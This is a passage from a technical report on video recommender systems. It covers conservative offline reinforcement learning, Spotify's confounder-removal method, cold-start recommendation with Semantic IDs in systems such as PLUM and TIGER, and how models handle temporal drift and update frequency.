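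Suppose the network correctly estimates that two repair videos are each worth 5 to the cyclist, but estimates that the tandem video is worth 9 when its true value is 3. The maximum is then 9, which inflates the estimated value of the preceding video, and then of the video before that. A live system would eventually recommend the tandem video and correct the error, but a fixed log contains no data to correct it.

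Conservative methods try to keep the policy near choices that the log can support. *Batch-constrained Q-learning*, or BCQ, considers only videos that the logging policy was reasonably likely to show. *Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, allows every video but adds a penalty during training:

log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)

The penalty falls when the network lowers its highest estimates or raises its estimate for the video in the log. In the cyclist's case, the estimate of 9 for the tandem receives about 96% of the downward pressure.

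Another approach charges the policy directly for differing from the logging policy. If the charge is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ β(a) × exp(Q(a)/α)

With α = 5, this policy would earn an average of 5.3 in the ten-item example, slightly less than uncorrected REINFORCE. With α = 1, it would earn 8.8. Caution can only reduce the reward here because we know exactly what each item is worth, but when the estimates are poor, it can prevent a much larger loss.

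The videos that the logging policy showed most are often popular ones, so staying close to that policy can make recommendations repetitive. Gao and colleagues tested several methods with simulated viewers based on KuaiRand's randomly inserted videos. Sessions ended under the same rules as in their KuaiRec tests.

| Method | Total reward | Videos per session | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|
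| BCQ | 0.9 | 2.0 | almost 100% |
| CQL | 2.0 | 9.0 | 78% |
| SQN | 0.9 | 4.6 | 62% |
| Policy trained on a user model, no penalty | 10.9 | 25.3 | 31% |

BCQ and CQL relied heavily on the dominant categories and had short sessions. But SQN, which combines Q-learning with next-item prediction, did no better than BCQ on total reward, so conservatism can't explain the whole gap. BCQ, CQL and SQN all learned directly from the log, and Gao and colleagues think the data were too sparse for them to learn when a session would end. The category shares were less consistent in a similar test on KuaiRec.

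In tests on KuaiRec, the share of dominant categories rose as the uncertainty penalty increased, which is better evidence that caution itself can narrow what people see.

The YouTube team had a different objection to restricting how much a policy can change. They argued that a platform's catalogue and its users' behaviour change quickly, so the policy sometimes has to change substantially too.

A milder option is to rank items by the low end of the range of likely values instead of the average. Chen and colleagues' survey describes simulated A/B tests in which this kind of pessimism led to fewer disappointing choices and could significantly increase the click rate. This ranking still disadvantages videos with little data, but a high enough estimate can overcome that.

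### Removing what an item reveals about its audience

Felekis and colleagues developed a method at Spotify that changes what the ranker learns about each item without altering the log or the policy's choices.

Suppose the old recommender showed videos with yellow thumbnails mainly to keen cyclists, who click on almost everything. A new ranker trained on its logs might learn that yellow thumbnails attract clicks, even if the colour makes no difference. Once deployed, it would then rate those videos too highly for people who rarely click. The viewer's enthusiasm is a *confounder* because it influences both which videos the old recommender showed and whether people clicked on them.

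The Spotify method looks for an item representation g(T) that maximises

J(g) = I(g(T); Y | Z) − λ × I(g(T); Z)

T is the item, Y is the response and Z is the information about the user. I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated.

I(g(T); Y | Z) measures how much the representation helps predict a known user's response. I(g(T); Z) measures how well the representation predicts who saw the item, and λ sets the penalty for that. The ranker still receives Z separately, so it can personalise its recommendations.

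To see why this should work, suppose an item consists of T_C, the features that affect the response, and T_N, the features that don't, such as thumbnail colour. Once we know T_C and Z, T_N adds nothing to the prediction. Keeping T_N would raise the penalty by λ × I(T_N; Z | T_C), so removing it improves J whenever λ is above zero and T_N adds information about the user beyond what T_C provides.

If λ is too large, the method will also remove useful information. A repair video's subject affects whether people click, but it also suggests the viewer was a cyclist, because the old recommender matched videos to people's interests. Compressing T_C becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds the ratio of the predictive information lost to the user information removed. We can't observe that threshold directly, so Felekis and colleagues recommend increasing λ from zero and choosing the largest value that keeps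 the ordinary offline score close to its starting value.

Calculating mutual information exactly isn't practical with real data, so Spotify trains a second network, called a critic, to match item representations with users, and adjusts the representations to make the matching harder. In the production model, the information the item representation carried about users fell by at least a factor of five, assuming the team's upper and lower estimates were valid.

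### Testing the Spotify method

Felekis and colleagues first tested the idea with real user and video features from KuaiRand and artificial clicks. They gave each video a label that had no effect on clicks but, in the training data, was strongly related to the user. For the shifted test, they assigned the labels at random and kept everything else the same.

| Method | AUC on the training mix | AUC after the shift |
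|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranker | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Exact importance weights | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Spotify method | 0.722 | 0.721 |

The ordinary ranker had learned to use the label and did worse once the label became random. Exact importance weights prevented the drop but lowered the score on the training mix, because large weights reduced the effective sample size. The Spotify method kept almost all of the original accuracy in both tests. However, the set-up favored this method, because the researchers had designed the label to be useless and the data included every confounder.

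The live experiment was a tougher test. It compared two versions of the ranker that builds personalised playlists, with the same capacity and similar offline scores. Over two weeks and with millions of users, the new version had these effects:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Track streams | +0.75% | +0.54% to +0.96% |
| Minutes played | +0.50% | +0.27% to +0.73% |
| Track skips | −0.61% | −0.74% to −0.47% |

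These are substantial gains for a mature service. Felekis and colleagues say they are of the same order of magnitude as the improvement from Spotify's previous rebuild of the whole ranker. We'd also expect equal offline scores and better live results from a model that performs better on candidates unlike those in the log. But the experiment doesn't prove that this explains the gains, because the penalty might have improved the ranker in another way, such as by reducing overfitting in general.

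The theory assumes that Z contains all the relevant confounders. If an older recommender chose items using people's searches and the new ranker has no search data, the penalty can't remove influence that comes only through those searches. Felekis and colleagues say that Spotify's data almost certainly omit some confounders, so the live gains suggest that the method can help even when the assumption holds only partly.

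The method doesn't require an estimate of the logging policy and adds no computation when the ranker is in use. That makes it attractive for a platform whose log combines recommendations from many old systems. It still learns only from responses in the log, so it can't replace exploration for types of video that the old systems never showed.

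## Recommending new videos and serving new users

Every method that learns from a log needs a record of how people responded. A new video has no responses, and a first-time user has no viewing history. Reweighting can't help with this *cold-start* problem, so the platform has to use other information, such as the video's content or the viewer's location.

### Why separate vectors fail on new videos

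YouTube's 2016 candidate generator learned each video's vector from records of who watched the video and who watched something else. A video uploaded after training has no such records. If the platform gave it a random vector, the video's score would be unrelated to its content, and a new guide to truing bicycle wheels would be no more likely to be recommended to a cyclist than a new pancake recipe.

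Making videos share vectors at random doesn't help either. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) describes a YouTube ranker that assigned hundreds of millions of videos to tens of millions of slots, each holding one vector. If there were ten times as many videos as slots, a new video would share its vector with about ten unrelated ones.

Tests on a small, fixed catalogue can hide the problem of recommending new items. Researchers often test a recommender by withholding the last item in each person's history, but other people's histories usually include that item, so the model already has a trained vector for it. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead splits seven public datasets by date, training on earlier data and testing on later data, as a platform has to. With this split, the target item never appeared in training in between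 25% and 95% of test cases.

### From a video's content to a Semantic ID

A *Semantic ID* is a short sequence of codes computed from a video's content. It takes the place of the arbitrary identifier, and similar videos get similar codes. The usual method has three steps:

1. A neural network turns the title, images and sound into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Videos with similar content have embeddings that are close together.
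2. The system compares the embedding with a fixed list of vectors, the first *codebook*, and records the number of the nearest one.
3. It subtracts that vector from the embedding and looks up the remainder in a second codebook. It can repeat this with more codebooks, each describing what the earlier ones missed.

The last two steps are called *residual quantisation*. For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a video is about cycling and one for how much it teaches. In the first codebook, code 1 is (8, 8) and code 2 is (2, 8). In the second, codes 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1).

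| Video | Embedding | First code | Remainder | Second code | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truing a wheel at home | (9.1, 8.2) | 1 | (1.1, 0.2) | 1 | 1-1 |
| Replacing a worn chain | (7.9, 9.1) | 1 | (−0.1, 1.1) | 3 | 1-3 |
| Making pancakes | (1.2, 8.1) | 2 | (−0.8, 0.1) | 2 | 2-2 |
| Adjusting a tandem's gears (new) | (7.1, 7.8) | 1 | (−0.9, −0.2) | 2 | 1-2 |

The three cycling videos share the prefix 1. If the model has learned that our cyclist likes videos whose IDs start with 1, it can use that to predict the cyclist's interest in the tandem video before anyone has watched it.

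A ranker can use these codes as inputs by learning a vector for each code or group of codes. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that such inputs improved cold-start performance at Google, Kuaishou and Meta.

A *generative recommender* produces the ID of the next video one code at a time. If it gives code 1 an 80% chance of coming first and code 2 a 10% chance of coming next, the tandem video has an 8% chance overall. To find several candidates, the system uses *beam search*, which keeps the most probable partial IDs at each step and extends them.

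### How PLUM builds its codes

PLUM, YouTube's generative recommender, is based on a Gemini language model. Its first codebook has 2,048 codes, and each later one has half as many as the one before. Three such codebooks would hold 3,584 codes in total, which could be combined into about 1.1 billion IDs.

He and colleagues combined several content embeddings for each video, since one embedding might capture the pictures but miss the words. During training, they also randomly switched off the later codes, which forced the early ones to carry the most important information.

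Comparing videos by content alone can miss what viewers care about. For example, a wheel-truing video and a review of spoke wrenches may look different but appeal to the same people. Researchers therefore trained a network to give similar representations to videos that people often watched together. The network still works from content, so it can apply what it has learned to a video that nobody has watched.

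In a simplified test, the new codes achieved a Recall@10 of 14.4%, compared with 12.3% for an earlier design. Without the training on videos watched together, the new codes achieved 12.6%.

### Teaching a language model about viewing

A language model may have been trained on a lot of text about bicycle wheels, but not on Semantic IDs or on data about what people tend to watch after a video about wheels. PLUM has to adapt the model to this unfamiliar data as well as generalize from old videos to new ones.

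*Continued pre-training* adds the codes to its vocabulary and trains the model to predict the next token, which may be a code or a piece of text. Half of the examples are viewing histories, which list each video's ID and channel, how much of it the person watched and how long ago. The other half pair IDs with titles, descriptions, captions and topics. This stage covers about 260 billion tokens.

*Fine-tuning* then trains the model to recommend videos. The input contains roughly 100 of the viewer's recent watches and facts about the viewer and the current video. The model learns to generate the ID of the video the viewer chose next. After this stage, more than 95% of the IDs it generates belong to real videos.

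To see what each stage contributed, He and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of the same network. Some started from a trained language model and others from random values. They used seven days of YouTube data and tested on the eighth:

| Starting point | Continued pre-training | Next-day Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | no | 0.19 |
| Language model | no | 0.23 |
| Random values | yes | 0.27 |
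| Language model | yes | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement came from continued pre-training. Starting from a language model added 0.04 without continued pre-training but only 0.01 with it, so knowledge from ordinary text seems to matter much less once the model has learned from viewing histories and video descriptions. The versions with continued pre-training were also trained far more in total, which may explain part of their lead.

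In a separate comparison of model sizes, larger models began to outperform smaller ones earlier in training when evaluated on the next day's data than when evaluated on the training data. He and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models generalise better to future data. Their largest model, with 3 billion active parameters, did not beat the one with 900 million, perhaps because the larger model had processed less than half as much data.

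### What PLUM changed on YouTube

The older production model kept nearly all its parameters in tables of video vectors, and its neural network accounted for only 0.4% of them. In PLUM the network accounts for 90%. These ratios compare the recommendations from each model that viewers actually saw:

| PLUM divided by the older model | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of videos covering 95% of impressions | 2.60 | 13.24 |
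| Click-through rate | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Watch time per view | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Share of the video watched per view | 1.32 | 1.03 |

The difference in range was largest among Shorts, YouTube's short clips. We'd expect a wider range if shared codes help the model recommend videos with little history. With long videos, people clicked more often and watched a larger share of each one, but they spent 28% less time per view. The videos PLUM recommended were probably shorter, which would be a drawback if the platform's main goal were more viewing time.

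In the live experiment, PLUM's candidates did better on every measure than extra ones from the older model:

| Change from adding PLUM | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click-through rate of the panel | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

PLUM clearly found good videos that the older model missed. But He and colleagues give no separate results for brand-new videos, either here or in the next-day test. The model has had some chance to learn about a rare video with 50 views, but not about one with no views.

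### Generalising from familiar patterns

In *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) used public datasets to compare TIGER, an early generative recommender that uses Semantic IDs, with SASRec, which has a separate vector for each item. They sorted test cases by whether the last item in a person's history and the item to predict had appeared one after the other in the training data.

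If many people watched the wheel video straight after the chain video, a model can memorise that pair. If the pair never occurred, the model may still be able to infer it from other pairs, for example if some people went from the chain video to one about spokes and others went from the spokes video to the wheel video.

On Amazon's sports products, SASRec scored an NDCG@10 of 0.282 on memorised pairs, against 0.166 for TIGER. On inferable pairs, TIGER led by 0.018 to 0.013. TIGER did better on inferable pairs in six of the seven datasets, while SASRec did better on memorised pairs in four. Combining the two models beat either one alone on every dataset, which fits YouTube's decision to add PLUM to its older systems rather than replace them.

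Much of TIGER's advantage came from patterns in the codes. Even when a pair of items was new, people in the training data had almost always moved between another pair with the same first codes. Smaller codebooks make items share more codes. In these tests, they improved performance on inferable pairs by about 10% on average and worsened it on memorised pairs by about 8%.

This kind of generalisation is useful, but it mostly connects items the model was trained on. Even among these items, Semantic IDs don't guarantee better recommendations. In *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared SASRec with 11 generative methods on three datasets, and a different method performed best on each. On short videos, SASRec had an NDCG@10 of 0.0156, compared with 0.0089 for TIGER. They removed new items from the test, so these rankings could change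 on a platform where many videos are new.

### Videos that nobody has watched

Results for completely new items are much worse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*, tested ten models on three datasets. One was MicroLens, a collection of short videos in which 730 of about 19,000 were absent from training:

| Model | Identifier | Recall@10, familiar videos | Recall@10, new videos |
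|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | separate vector | 8.4% | 0.07% |
| TIGER | Semantic ID | 7.2% | 0.43% |
| OneRec | Semantic ID | 8.4% | 0.78% |
| TID | title | 4.7% | 1.21% |

Semantic IDs improved on SASRec's results, but the models still missed more than 99% of the new videos people chose. TID, which generates a video's title instead of a code, did best on new videos and worst on familiar ones. Titles use words the language model has already learned, but many videos have similar titles. A larger language model improved TIGER's results only slightly.

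The toy example shows why a good code may not be enough to get a new video recommended. The tandem video's ID is 1-2. In training, code 1 appeared in cycling videos and code 2 in the pancake recipe, but code 2 never followed code 1. The model learned that code 1 leads to 1-1 or 1-3, so it may correctly predict a cycling video and still assign the tandem video a probability near zero.

Zhang and colleagues observed this in TIGER. For familiar items, its accuracy rose from 10% on the first code to 82% on the third, because by then only one or two valid codes usually remained. For new items, accuracy fell from 7% to 3%, because once the model had taken a familiar branch, it could rarely get back to the right one. On a dataset of toys, cutting each codebook from 256 codes to 32 doubled recall on new items from 0.34% to 0.68%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 6.5% to 6.0%. Only 48 toys were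 new, so the doubling may not hold elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the model had failed to learn people's tastes or had learned them but failed to produce the right codes. They kept the part of TIGER that summarises a person's history but used it to score every candidate directly. On a dataset of technology posts from the social network Weibo, the share of test cases with a correct new item in the top 20 rose from zero to 2.9%. The summary therefore contained useful information that the code-by-code method couldn't use. On another Weibo dataset, however, direct scoring reduced the success rate for familiar items from 76% to 33%.

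These tests may exaggerate the difficulty for YouTube. Amazon's sports dataset has about 18,000 products, while two codebooks of 256 codes each allow 65,536 two-code prefixes, so most prefixes have no products. With PLUM's codebook sizes, every billion videos would average nearly 500 per two-code prefix. A new YouTube video is therefore much more likely to share its early codes with videos in the training data, though perhaps not its last codes.

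*Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a version of YouTube's generative retrieval that can produce only the IDs of 20 million fresh videos. In the toy example, if the tandem video were the only fresh cycling video, the model would reach it as soon as it chose code 1. This restriction improved the main live measures, which is the most direct evidence in this report that a generative recommender can serve new videos well at scale.

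Retraining helps once people have started to respond to new items. In *SIDScope*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied a catalogue of tools in which 275 items had no Semantic ID. Giving these items IDs left recall on them at zero, because the model had never learned to produce those IDs. After fine-tuning, Recall@20 was between 12.0% and 12.7%. The training data probably included people's use of some of these items, so the result is stronger evidence for retraining soon after people begin using new items than for recommending items with no history.

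### What Snapchat found

Snapchat's system for short videos, SnapLGR, follows PLUM's general design with a smaller language model. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (Collins, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the company's existing generative recommender in a seven-day live experiment. SnapLGR increased view time by 0.37%, with a margin of error of 0.27 percentage points, and the number of deep sessions by 0.18%.

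The existing system already used Semantic IDs, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of having them. The experiment also changed the codes, the network and the serving software at the same time. Offline tests with the same codes suggest that the type of network and its size mattered most. Recall@32 was 10.8% for a network that started from random values, 11.0% for one that started from a language model, and 11.1% when the language model also had continued pre-training.

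Continued pre-training helped much less at Snapchat than at YouTube, probably because Snapchat used a narrower version. Collins and colleagues trained only the language model's vectors for the new codes, using video descriptions. PLUM's version also used viewing histories.

Snapchat's codes lost most of what they had learned from text. Collins and colleagues measured how closely the distances between code vectors matched the distances between the videos' descriptions. The correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.32 during continued pre-training, then fell to 0.17 after fine-tuning on viewing histories. It was 0.16 in a model that skipped continued pre-training. Fine-tuning may therefore erase some of the knowledge a platform hopes to use for new videos.

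Snapchat has another way to recommend new videos. Only 32% of its videos have a unique Semantic ID, so an ID usually stands for a group of similar videos. The model predicts which groups a person will like, and a separate step picks videos from each one. A new video can join a familiar group without the model having to produce an unfamiliar ID. But the separate step favours videos with a high estimated value, which may put videos with no history at a disadvantage.

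### What a platform can tell about a new viewer

New viewers are usually easier to serve than new videos. Many recommenders calculate a viewer's vector from their viewing history instead of keeping a separate one for each person. After a newcomer has watched two repair videos, the model can use what it learned from everyone else who watched them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by leaving 10% of users out of training and then giving the models between one and ten items from each of those users' histories. On MicroLens, TIGER's Recall@10 was 5.5% for these users, compared with 7.1% for users seen in training. SASRec fell further, from 8.4% to 5.1%. GRU4Rec, an older model that processes a history one item at a time, dropped from 7.1% to 1.0%, so a model can do badly on new users even if it doesn't store a separate vector for each person.

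A new user may have no viewing history on a first visit, but the app can still detect their device, language setting, rough location and time of day. This context may be enough to choose the right language and avoid videos that are unavailable in their country. If they arrived through a link to a wheel-truing video, that link is a much stronger clue than any of the others.

It won't show whether the person is a beginner or a mechanic, or came for cycling at all. The platform can ask about interests directly, and a model like PLUM, which accepts text as input, could use the answers without a viewing history. But each question delays the first video, and people may name subjects they admire more than they watch. The platform can also start by recommending videos on several different subjects, since a click on one reveals a preference. This form of exploration is especially valuable when the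 platform knows so little about the user.

### Why established users are a poor guide

Established users stayed partly because the old recommender suited them, so their preferences may be a poor substitute for missing data about new users.

Suppose 1,000 people try an app, 600 who want comedy and 400 who want tutorials. The homepage shows mostly comedy, so half of the comedy fans come back but only a tenth of the tutorial fans do. The app's established users are now 300 comedy fans and 40 tutorial fans, so 88% of them prefer comedy, compared with 60% of newcomers. A model trained on the established users would show newcomers too much comedy and drive away more of the tutorial fans.

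Training on the same number of examples from each user, as YouTube did in 2016, doesn't make up for the missing data from people who left after one visit. Importance weights could in principle correct the mix of users by counting each tutorial fan 3.4 times and each comedy fan 0.68 times, but the platform can't tell which type a new user is before they have watched anything. It can at least record first visits, including those that ended without a click, and measure the model's error on them separately.

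The same input can also mean different things for new and established users. An established user who skips a cycling video may have seen enough cycling videos that week, while a newcomer who skips it may have no interest in bicycles. A model trained mostly on long histories could easily mistake one reason for the other.

Tests of new-user performance can have this bias as well. Zhang and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than five interactions before they chose their "new" users, so the models were never tested on people who looked at one slate and left for good.

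## Keeping the model current as videos and tastes change

A recommender that handles new videos and new users well at launch will still get worse if nobody updates it. People upload videos every second, and one that was popular last week may interest almost nobody now. This is *temporal drift*, distributional shift that arises as time passes between training and use. It can change the mix of inputs, how people respond to them, or both.

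### How drift appears in the error

Suppose engineers stop updating a model and record the percentage of responses it predicts wrongly each day. These invented figures show three patterns they might see:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Weekly cycle | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
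| Shock on Thursday | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Gradual drift is easy to miss because the daily rise in error may be smaller than the ordinary variation between days. If the team retrains the model every Monday, the error drops and then climbs again.

Engineers can remove a weekly cycle from their error measurements by comparing each day with the same day a week earlier. Error can also follow a daily cycle, for instance changing when children come home from school. A model can learn these cycles if it has the day of the week and the hour as inputs and trains on several weeks of data. Retraining every night on only the latest day could increase the error, since Monday's model would have just learned from Sunday's viewers.

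Shocks include breaking news, a big sale or an engineer removing an input the model relies on. A daily average of the model's error can hide a short shock. If the error is 16% for two hours and 10% for the other 22, the daily average is only 10.5%.

A model's error may rise because the model is out of date or because viewing is harder to predict on some days. To check which, engineers can test a freshly trained model on the same data. If it does no better, retraining won't help.

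### Why the test data must come later

In a random split, engineers shuffle the log and set aside some rows for testing. The training data then include rows from the same days as the test rows, and even from later days, which a live recommender never has.

This can favour the wrong model. Suppose a video's click rate is 30% on day 1 and falls by 2 percentage points a day, to 12% on day 10. Model A learns a separate click rate for each date. Model B predicts that each day's rate will match the previous day's.

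| | Error in a random split of days 1–10 | Prediction for day 11 | Error on day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | about 0 points | 21% | 11 points |
| Model B | 2 points | 12% | 2 points |

Model A does best on the random split because it has training rows from every date in the test. On day 11 the true rate is 10%, but Model A has no data for that date, so it predicts its ten-day average.

Few real recommenders store a click rate for each date, but they can pick up the same information in other ways. For example, a video's total view count at the end of the log reveals whether it later became popular.

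The solution is to test on data from after the training period, as He and colleagues did when they trained PLUM on seven days of data and tested it on the eighth day. If the live model will be a day old when it makes predictions, the test should include the same delay.

A single test day may be unusual, so it's better to repeat the test as time moves forward. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, tested ByteDance's near-real-time training system this way. They trained a model on the first five days of a week of advertising data and divided the last two days into blocks in time order. The model made predictions for each block before training on it.

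### The age of a training example

YouTube's 2016 candidate generator learned from several weeks of viewing. Covington and colleagues explain that such a model tends to predict a video's average popularity over that period, which puts recent uploads at a disadvantage.

Suppose the training data cover 28 days with the same number of watches each day. A video uploaded two days ago has received 1% of watches each day since, while an older one has received a steady 0.1%. Over the whole period, the new video accounts for only 2/28 of 1%, or 0.07%, of watches. The model would rank the new video below the older one, even though the new video is now ten times as popular.

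The engineers corrected this by adding an input called *example age*, which measures how long before the end of the training period a watch took place. It is the age of the logged watch, so one video can have examples of many different ages. In our example, the model can learn that the new video's share is 1% when the example age is near zero and 0% when it is above two days.

When the system serves recommendations, it sets the example age to zero or slightly below, so the model predicts for the very end of the training period instead of for an average day within it.

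The Morning Paper reproduces a chart from the YouTube paper that compares a video's actual popularity with predictions made with and without example age as an input. The predictions that used example age followed the actual pattern much more closely. Covington and colleagues also reported better offline precision and a large increase in watch time on recent uploads in live experiments, though they gave no figures for this.

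Example age gives the model no information about what happens after training ends. If the model is used for a week, an age of zero still refers to the last day of its training data.

### How quickly platforms update

The simplest approach is periodic retraining, which means training a new model or fine-tuning the old one on a fixed schedule. *ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes hourly or daily fine-tuning on new data as common in industry.

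Continuous training keeps updating the same model as new logs arrive. YouTube trains *TokenMinds* this way on daily logs, and its 2019 policy received new data within a day.

Monolith can respond within minutes:

1. One stream of data records what the system knew when it made each recommendation, and another records what the user did. A program matches the two to create training examples.
2. The training machines update the model as these examples arrive.
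3. Every few minutes or less, the system copies the user and item vectors that have changed to the machines that serve recommendations.
4. It copies the rest of the neural network once a day, when traffic is low.

The full model can take up several terabytes, so copying all of it every minute would be impractical. If 100,000 vectors change in a minute, the system can send just those, which take up about 400 megabytes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, and Liu and colleagues noticed no obvious loss from leaving it up to a day behind.

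In their test on a week of advertising data, they compared different update intervals with a model that stopped learning after the first five days:

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.7966 | 0.7942 |
| 1 hour | 0.7978 | 0.7944 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7980 | 0.7943 |

Most of the gain came from updating every five hours. Going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.0002.

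In a live experiment on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the effect was much bigger, with AUC between 14% and 18% higher on each of seven days. But Liu and colleagues don't say how often the comparison model was retrained, so the result doesn't show whether updating every minute is much better than updating every hour. People may also respond differently to adverts and videos.

A recommender can react quickly without changing its parameters if its inputs are fresh. In YouTube's 2016 system, a new watch could change the viewer's vector and affect the next page straight away. Recommending livestreams also requires fresh information about the item, because a streamer may talk about bicycles at noon and cooking an hour later. *SSRLive* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system that gives each livestream one Semantic ID based on past broadcasts and another based on what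 is happening now. Watch time rose by 3.38% in a live experiment, but the system also introduced a new network, so the changing IDs may account for only part of the gain.

### What faster updating costs

Training that starts too soon may not give people time to respond. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* explains that labelling an advert as ignored as soon as it is served creates false negatives, because some people will engage with it later. Waiting for those responses makes the labels more accurate but delays training.

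One compromise is to record every recommendation as a negative at first and add a positive example if a click arrives. With 1,000 recommendations and 100 later clicks, the model trains on 1,100 examples and learns a click rate of 100/1,100, or 9.1%, instead of the true 10%. If the model predicts b, the corrected rate is b/(1 − b), which here gives 10%. The correction works only once the late clicks have arrived, so very recent recommendations will still look worse than they are.

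Watch time causes a similar problem. Ten minutes after a recommendation, the log can contain at most ten minutes of viewing, even if the person goes on to finish a 40-minute film. A system that trains on these partial records would undervalue long videos.

Fast updating can also make a model forget. Suppose a model normally predicts a click rate of 10% for football videos, and each night its prediction moves 30% of the way towards that day's rate. The true rate rises to 20% during a two-day tournament. The prediction rises to 13% after the first day and 15.1% after the second, so it is about 5 percentage points too high when the true rate returns to 10%. A model that moved only 10% of the way each night would be 1.9 points too high, but it would adapt less during the tournament.

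Monolith saves memory by deleting vectors for users and items that have been inactive for a set time, and by creating a vector for an ID only after it has appeared often enough. A newly uploaded video may therefore have no vector of its own at first, no matter how often the system updates.

Rapid updates can also spread mistakes quickly. If a logging error records every click as a skip, a model that updates each minute will soon start learning from the false records. The team then has to restore an earlier copy of the model. Monolith saves a copy once a day, and Liu and colleagues found that saving copies this rarely caused almost no loss of quality. They calculated that with 1,000 machines and 15 million daily users, a machine failure would lose a day's updates for about 15,000 users once every ten days. This is a good case for daily copies as protection against hardware failures, but a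 logging error could affect every user at once.

Frequent updates also speed up drift caused by the recommender itself, because its choices affect its own training data sooner.

### Making the model less sensitive to short-term changes

Zhu and colleagues tried to make a model handle drift better without updating it more often. Their method, ELBO_TDS, is part of product search at the shopping platform Shopee. The method assumes that people and products have fairly stable characteristics, with temporary fluctuations around them.

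For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. Make several altered copies, four in the main experiments. The alterations nudge statistics such as recent click rates up or down, hide parts of the user's history and drop some category information. Each copy changes only some of the features.
2. Use a neural network to turn each copy into a short list of numbers, z.
3. Penalise differences between the copies' values of z, so that small temporary changes have less effect.
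4. Train a second network to reconstruct the original features from z. Without this step, the first network could make the copies agree by discarding useful differences between people.
5. Train the model to predict the response from the original, unaltered example.

The total loss is

prediction error + α × (reconstruction error + differences between copies)

where α controls the strength of the last two terms. Zhu and colleagues derive these terms from an *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, a quantity that is easier to maximise than the full probability of the data.

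Shopee's data provide limited support for the assumption that characteristics are stable. For most products, the standard deviation of the three-day click rate was less than four times its average. Zhu and colleagues consider this stable, but a standard deviation of even twice the average would be a large fluctuation. They also found that categorical features, such as product type, changed from day to day. In the first version of their paper, they reported that these differences gradually built up, but in a later version they reported no significant buildup.

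In the live experiment, they added the method to two ranking stages and compared the result with the ordinary system, which also trained on new data as it arrived. Over two weeks, sales value per user rose by 2.33%, and human ratings of relevance rose by 0.2%. After launch, separate tests of each stage showed a gain of about 2% from the later stage and 0.6% from the earlier one.

A major sale took place during those two weeks. Over three days around the sale, Zhu and colleagues measured how well each system predicted responses in the next hour. The ordinary system's AUC fell sharply when the sale began. The modified system's AUC was much more stable and recovered sooner, as we'd expect if the method made the model less sensitive to sudden changes. But this was only one sale, and the 2.33% gain might have been smaller in two ordinary weeks.

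The extra copies increased training time per batch from about 1.0 to 1.6 seconds but had almost no effect on prediction time.

### What may not carry over to video

Some evidence from video comes from Zhu and colleagues, who divided a small version of KuaiRand into ten periods and tested on the last one. When they trained the model only to predict likes, ELBO_TDS raised AUC from 0.905 to 0.911. Training on altered copies without the two extra loss terms gave 0.903, so the copies alone weren't enough. However, GAUC, a related measure that compares examples within groups such as one user's recommendations, rose only from 0.509 to 0.519, and both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

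A product's sales may jump during a promotion and then return to normal, but many videos are popular for a few days and never regain that popularity. If a new video's click rate suddenly doubles, that may be the best sign that more people would like to see it. A method that makes the model less sensitive to recent click rates could slow the model's response.

Shoppers using product search have also typed in what they want, while a homepage recommender has to infer it. And a shopping platform knows when its sales will begin. *DART*, an Amazon method that gives a ranker forecasts as inputs, uses this predictability. In offline tests, it raised mean reciprocal rank, which rewards placing the right item near the top, by 11% during promotions and 7% beforehand. A video platform could prepare similarly for scheduled events such as a cup final, but not for unexpected ones such as an earthquake.

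### Choosing a window, an update interval and alarms

A longer training window gives the model more data but makes more of it out of date. Suppose we average the last w days to estimate today's click rate, which rises or falls by δ each day. If σ is the standard deviation of the random error in one day's figure, the expected squared error is

σ²/w + (δ(w − 1)/2)²

As the window gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. For a video shown 1,000 times a day with a click rate of about 10%, σ is 0.95 percentage points. If the rate changes by 0.2 points a day, a four-day window gives the smallest typical error, 0.56 points, compared with 0.95 for one day and 2.7 for 28 days. For a video shown 100,000 times a day, a one-day window is enough.

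In practice, the team doesn't know how fast each preference is changing. Baby, Tang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, show that it is possible to estimate the latest value in a noisy series with optimal error bounds without knowing the amount of drift in advance. A full recommender is harder to analyse, so a team can choose its settings by replaying old logs:

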